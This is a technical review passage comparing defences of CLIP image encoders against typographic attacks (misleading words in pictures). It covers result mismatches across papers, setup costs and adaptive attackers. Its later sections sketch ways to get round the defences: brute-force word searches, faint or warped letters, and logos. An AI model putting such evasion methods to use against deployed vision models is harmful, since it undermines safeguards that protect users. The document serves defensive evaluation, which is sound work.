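The prefix lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points on average and improved results on every attack set. Its 12-point gain on the edited pictures is useful evidence because the photographs of real attacks mostly show handwritten notes. However, the edited pictures are computer-generated, and the editing model sometimes got the text wrong.

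The clean score probably makes the prefix look better than it is, because the prefix learns from ImageNet-100 classes and did worse on aircraft. Dyslexify also uses ImageNet-100 to choose its heads, and when Hufe and colleagues tested it on ViT-L, it lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food. Neither comparison covers as wide a range of clean pictures as the ten collections used for ViT-B/32.

### A mismatch in the Disentangling scores

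The apparent gain of 22 points on Disentangling is too large, because the scores for the prefix and for undefended CLIP seem to come from different numbers of photographs. In the results for individual encoders, the prefix's scores match whole numbers of photographs out of 180, the full size of the set. The scores for undefended CLIP and for Liu and colleagues' head methods match whole numbers out of 160. On the PAINT set, the totals appear to be 103 and 110.

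The same team's earlier concept-localization paper reports identical scores for the prefix, but all the Disentangling scores there are consistent with a test set of 180 photographs, and all the PAINT scores with one of 103. Undefended CLIP averages 51.3% on Disentangling in that paper, so the prefix raised the average by about 16 points.

The concept-localization paper therefore allows a fairer comparison. Its own method also suppresses heads, but examines their outputs along random directions instead of learning a dictionary. The next table pools the paper's three sets of photographs (1,283 in total) and gives the percentage correct.

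| Encoder | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify, rerun | Concept localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 52.1 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 77.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 58.3 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 75.6 |
| Average | 54.6 | 64.5 | 67.3 | 72.9 |

Concept localization leads the prefix by only about 3 points on the two smallest encoders, but by 10 to 13 on the three largest. The prefix remains a reasonable choice for a small encoder, especially if an archive's owner wants to keep its stored embeddings.

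The prefix gained 11 to 12 points on the three smaller encoders and about 7 on the two largest. Most of the difference comes from Disentangling, where the prefix helped ViT-B/16 classify 58 more photographs correctly, but ViT-g/14 and ViT-bigG/14 only three more each. On RTA-100 its gains stayed between 7 and 10 points, and on the PAINT photographs its largest gain was on the largest encoder. Disentangling has only eight attack words, so these results don't establish that prefixes generally become weaker as encoders grow.

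### How much to trust the ranking

Liu and colleagues' own method ranks first in their comparison. Both of their papers report the same prefix scores, so the second isn't an independent check. The label-free paper's rerun of Dyslexify also scored lower than its developers' version, by 7 points on Disentangling and 2.4 on RTA-100. Dyslexify beats the prefix on Disentangling in the developers' scores but loses to it in the rerun.

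The images used to find the heads may explain part of this. In the concept-localization paper, the team ran Dyslexify's search on 0.1% of the ImageNet training set and got 67.0% on RTA-100 with ViT-g/14, compared with 59.9% in the label-free paper and 62.0% in the developers' own tests. Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller sample selects nearly the same heads, but these results suggest that the outcome can vary more than their finding implies.

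Prefix results also vary between studies. Hufe and colleagues trained their ViT-L prefix for six epochs in batches of 64, whereas the original recipe used ten epochs in batches of 512. Their prefix scored 82.8% on Disentangling, classifying ten more photographs correctly than the ViT-L prefix in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. On RTA-100, the two prefixes differed by less than a percentage point. A small lead on Disentangling is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

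Head suppression's advantage over an undefended model is better established. The label-free paper gives paired confidence intervals for its own methods, but not for the lead over the prefix. On RTA-100 with ViT-B/16, suppressing heads chosen by clarity gained 9.7 points (95% interval 7.5 to 11.9). On the PAINT photographs with ViT-L/14, the interval ran from −2.7 to 15.5, so the gain there could be due to chance.

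Liu and colleagues also ran a control that is missing for the prefix, and it shows that the choice of heads matters for classification. For each encoder, they suppressed 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each as large as the set chosen by clarity. On pictures with added words, the average effect of random suppression ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. Suppressing the heads chosen by clarity gained 12.8 to 23.3 points on these pictures and beat the best random set on every encoder, though by only 0.2 points on ViT-bigG/14. Random suppression also lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average.

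The same control gives a much weaker result for chatbots, which have no class prompt to hold a prefix. Suppressing the selected heads in their image encoders raised accuracy on questions about attacked pictures by at most 2.4 points, and accuracy barely changed for the InternVL models. For Gemma-3 12B, suppressing random heads worked as well as suppressing the selected ones on the easy and medium questions, but not on the hard ones.

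### Two other comparators

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* used a sparse autoencoder as another way to remove writing inside the encoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's output into many features, only some of which are active at once, so a user can suppress those that respond to text. The paper claims state-of-the-art protection against typographic attacks on a ViT-B/32. Liu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to the prefix's, but they left it out of their tests because they had problems accessing the code.

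Blurring the text before the picture is passed to CLIP is another strong defence, and it beat Dyslexify on printed words. When Hufe and colleagues combined the two methods, accuracy averaged 76.2% across five encoders, slightly below the 76.8% for blurring alone, so suppressing the heads added nothing once the text was blurred. They did not test the prefix on the same pictures.

### What each defence costs to install

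Some costs arise once per encoder, while others grow with the number of stored pictures. The table lists both kinds.

| Defence | Pictures and labels | What it trains | Access it needs | Existing image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | Photographs with class labels | One vector, 512 numbers in ViT-B/32 | Word vectors at the text encoder's input | Remain valid |
| PAINT | Photographs with class labels | The image encoder | All the image encoder's weights | Run the encoder on every picture again |
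| Forget-to-spell projection | Photographs with class labels and a word list | 131,072 numbers | Finished embeddings | Multiply each by a matrix |
| Dyslexify | Photographs with class labels | Nothing | Attention heads in the image encoder | Run the encoder again |
| Heads chosen by clarity | Photographs without labels | A dictionary, used only to choose heads | Attention heads in the image encoder | Run the encoder again |
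| Concept localization | 1,280 photographs without labels, plus added text | Nothing | Attention heads in the image encoder | Run the encoder again |

The prefix's clearest practical advantage is that it is the only defence in the table that leaves existing image embeddings unchanged. But the text encoder must accept a vector that doesn't correspond to any word, so users can't add the prefix through an online service that takes only typed prompts. The projection needs the least access to the model, because it works on embeddings that such a service might return.

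Head suppression is faster to set up, particularly in its newest form. On the same graphics card, Hufe and colleagues took about an hour to find heads in ViT-B and four hours to train a prefix. For ViT-L, both took about six and a half hours. Liu and colleagues needed between 7.5 and 46 seconds per encoder for concept localization, on a different card and with far fewer pictures. For a large archive, though, the time saved may be small compared with the time needed to run the encoder on every stored picture again.

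With the automatic switch, the archive's owner would still have to run every picture through the encoder to find out which embeddings change. Most embeddings of pictures without writing would stay the same, because the switch suppresses a head only when the head's output is unusually strong. The switch also requires labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its threshold by accuracy on attacked pictures.

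They overstate the computation needed to train a prefix, because they include backpropagation through the image encoder. The prefix enters only the text encoder and can't affect an image's embedding. A developer could compute the embeddings of the clean and attacked training images once, store them, and run only the text encoder during training. This would reduce training time by an unknown amount.

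### Attackers who know about the defence

In all these comparisons, the misleading words were chosen without regard to the defence. Security researchers normally also test a defence with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get round it. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this practice but say it isn't feasible here because typographic attacks are non-differentiable. Letters and words change in separate steps, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient to a more harmful word.

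That is a weak reason to leave out the test, since an attacker can try many words and keep the one that works best. OpenAI's researchers found "trash" partly by trying short class names, and Qraitem and colleagues screened tens of thousands of pieces of text and graphics. An attacker with a copy of the defended model could run a similar search using only the model's outputs.

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would withstand such a search. Suppose it withstands each of ten words on 60% of pictures. It would withstand all ten on 60% of pictures if the same pictures failed every time, but on only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) if the failures were independent. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. A useful test would give the attacker a fixed number of attempts per picture and report the share of pictures on which the model withstood them all.

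Against Defense-Prefix, an attacker could search for effective words by comparing candidates using the prefixed prompts, which still respond somewhat to writing. Against the automatic switch, faint or partly hidden letters might affect the embedding without making any head's output strong enough to trigger suppression. Liu and colleagues suggest that very low contrast and extreme warping could plausibly get round their defence. They also mention handwriting, but three of their test sets contain handwritten notes, so they may mean styles that differ more from print. They leave measuring the loss of reading ability to future work.

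Changing only the wording may not help an attacker much against head suppression. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, text attribution ranked the heads in almost the same order on ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and in a similar order on ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads seem to respond more to the form of writing than to its meaning, so suppression might also work on words in another language that uses similar letters. The result is weaker evidence about Arabic or Chinese writing, and it is not evidence about the prefix, which changes the prompts.

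Logos could be harder to stop. When the researchers looked for the heads to suppress in ViT-H/14, textures and plain rectangles worked poorly as substitutes for writing. If a logo without letters reaches the embedding through other heads, suppressing the text-reading ones may do little against it. The comparisons of learned prefixes, PAINT, projections and head suppression mostly use single English words or short class names as attacks, and don't include logos, text in other languages or whole sentences. A user who expects a poster full of text or a company logo would need to test the defence on such pictures first.
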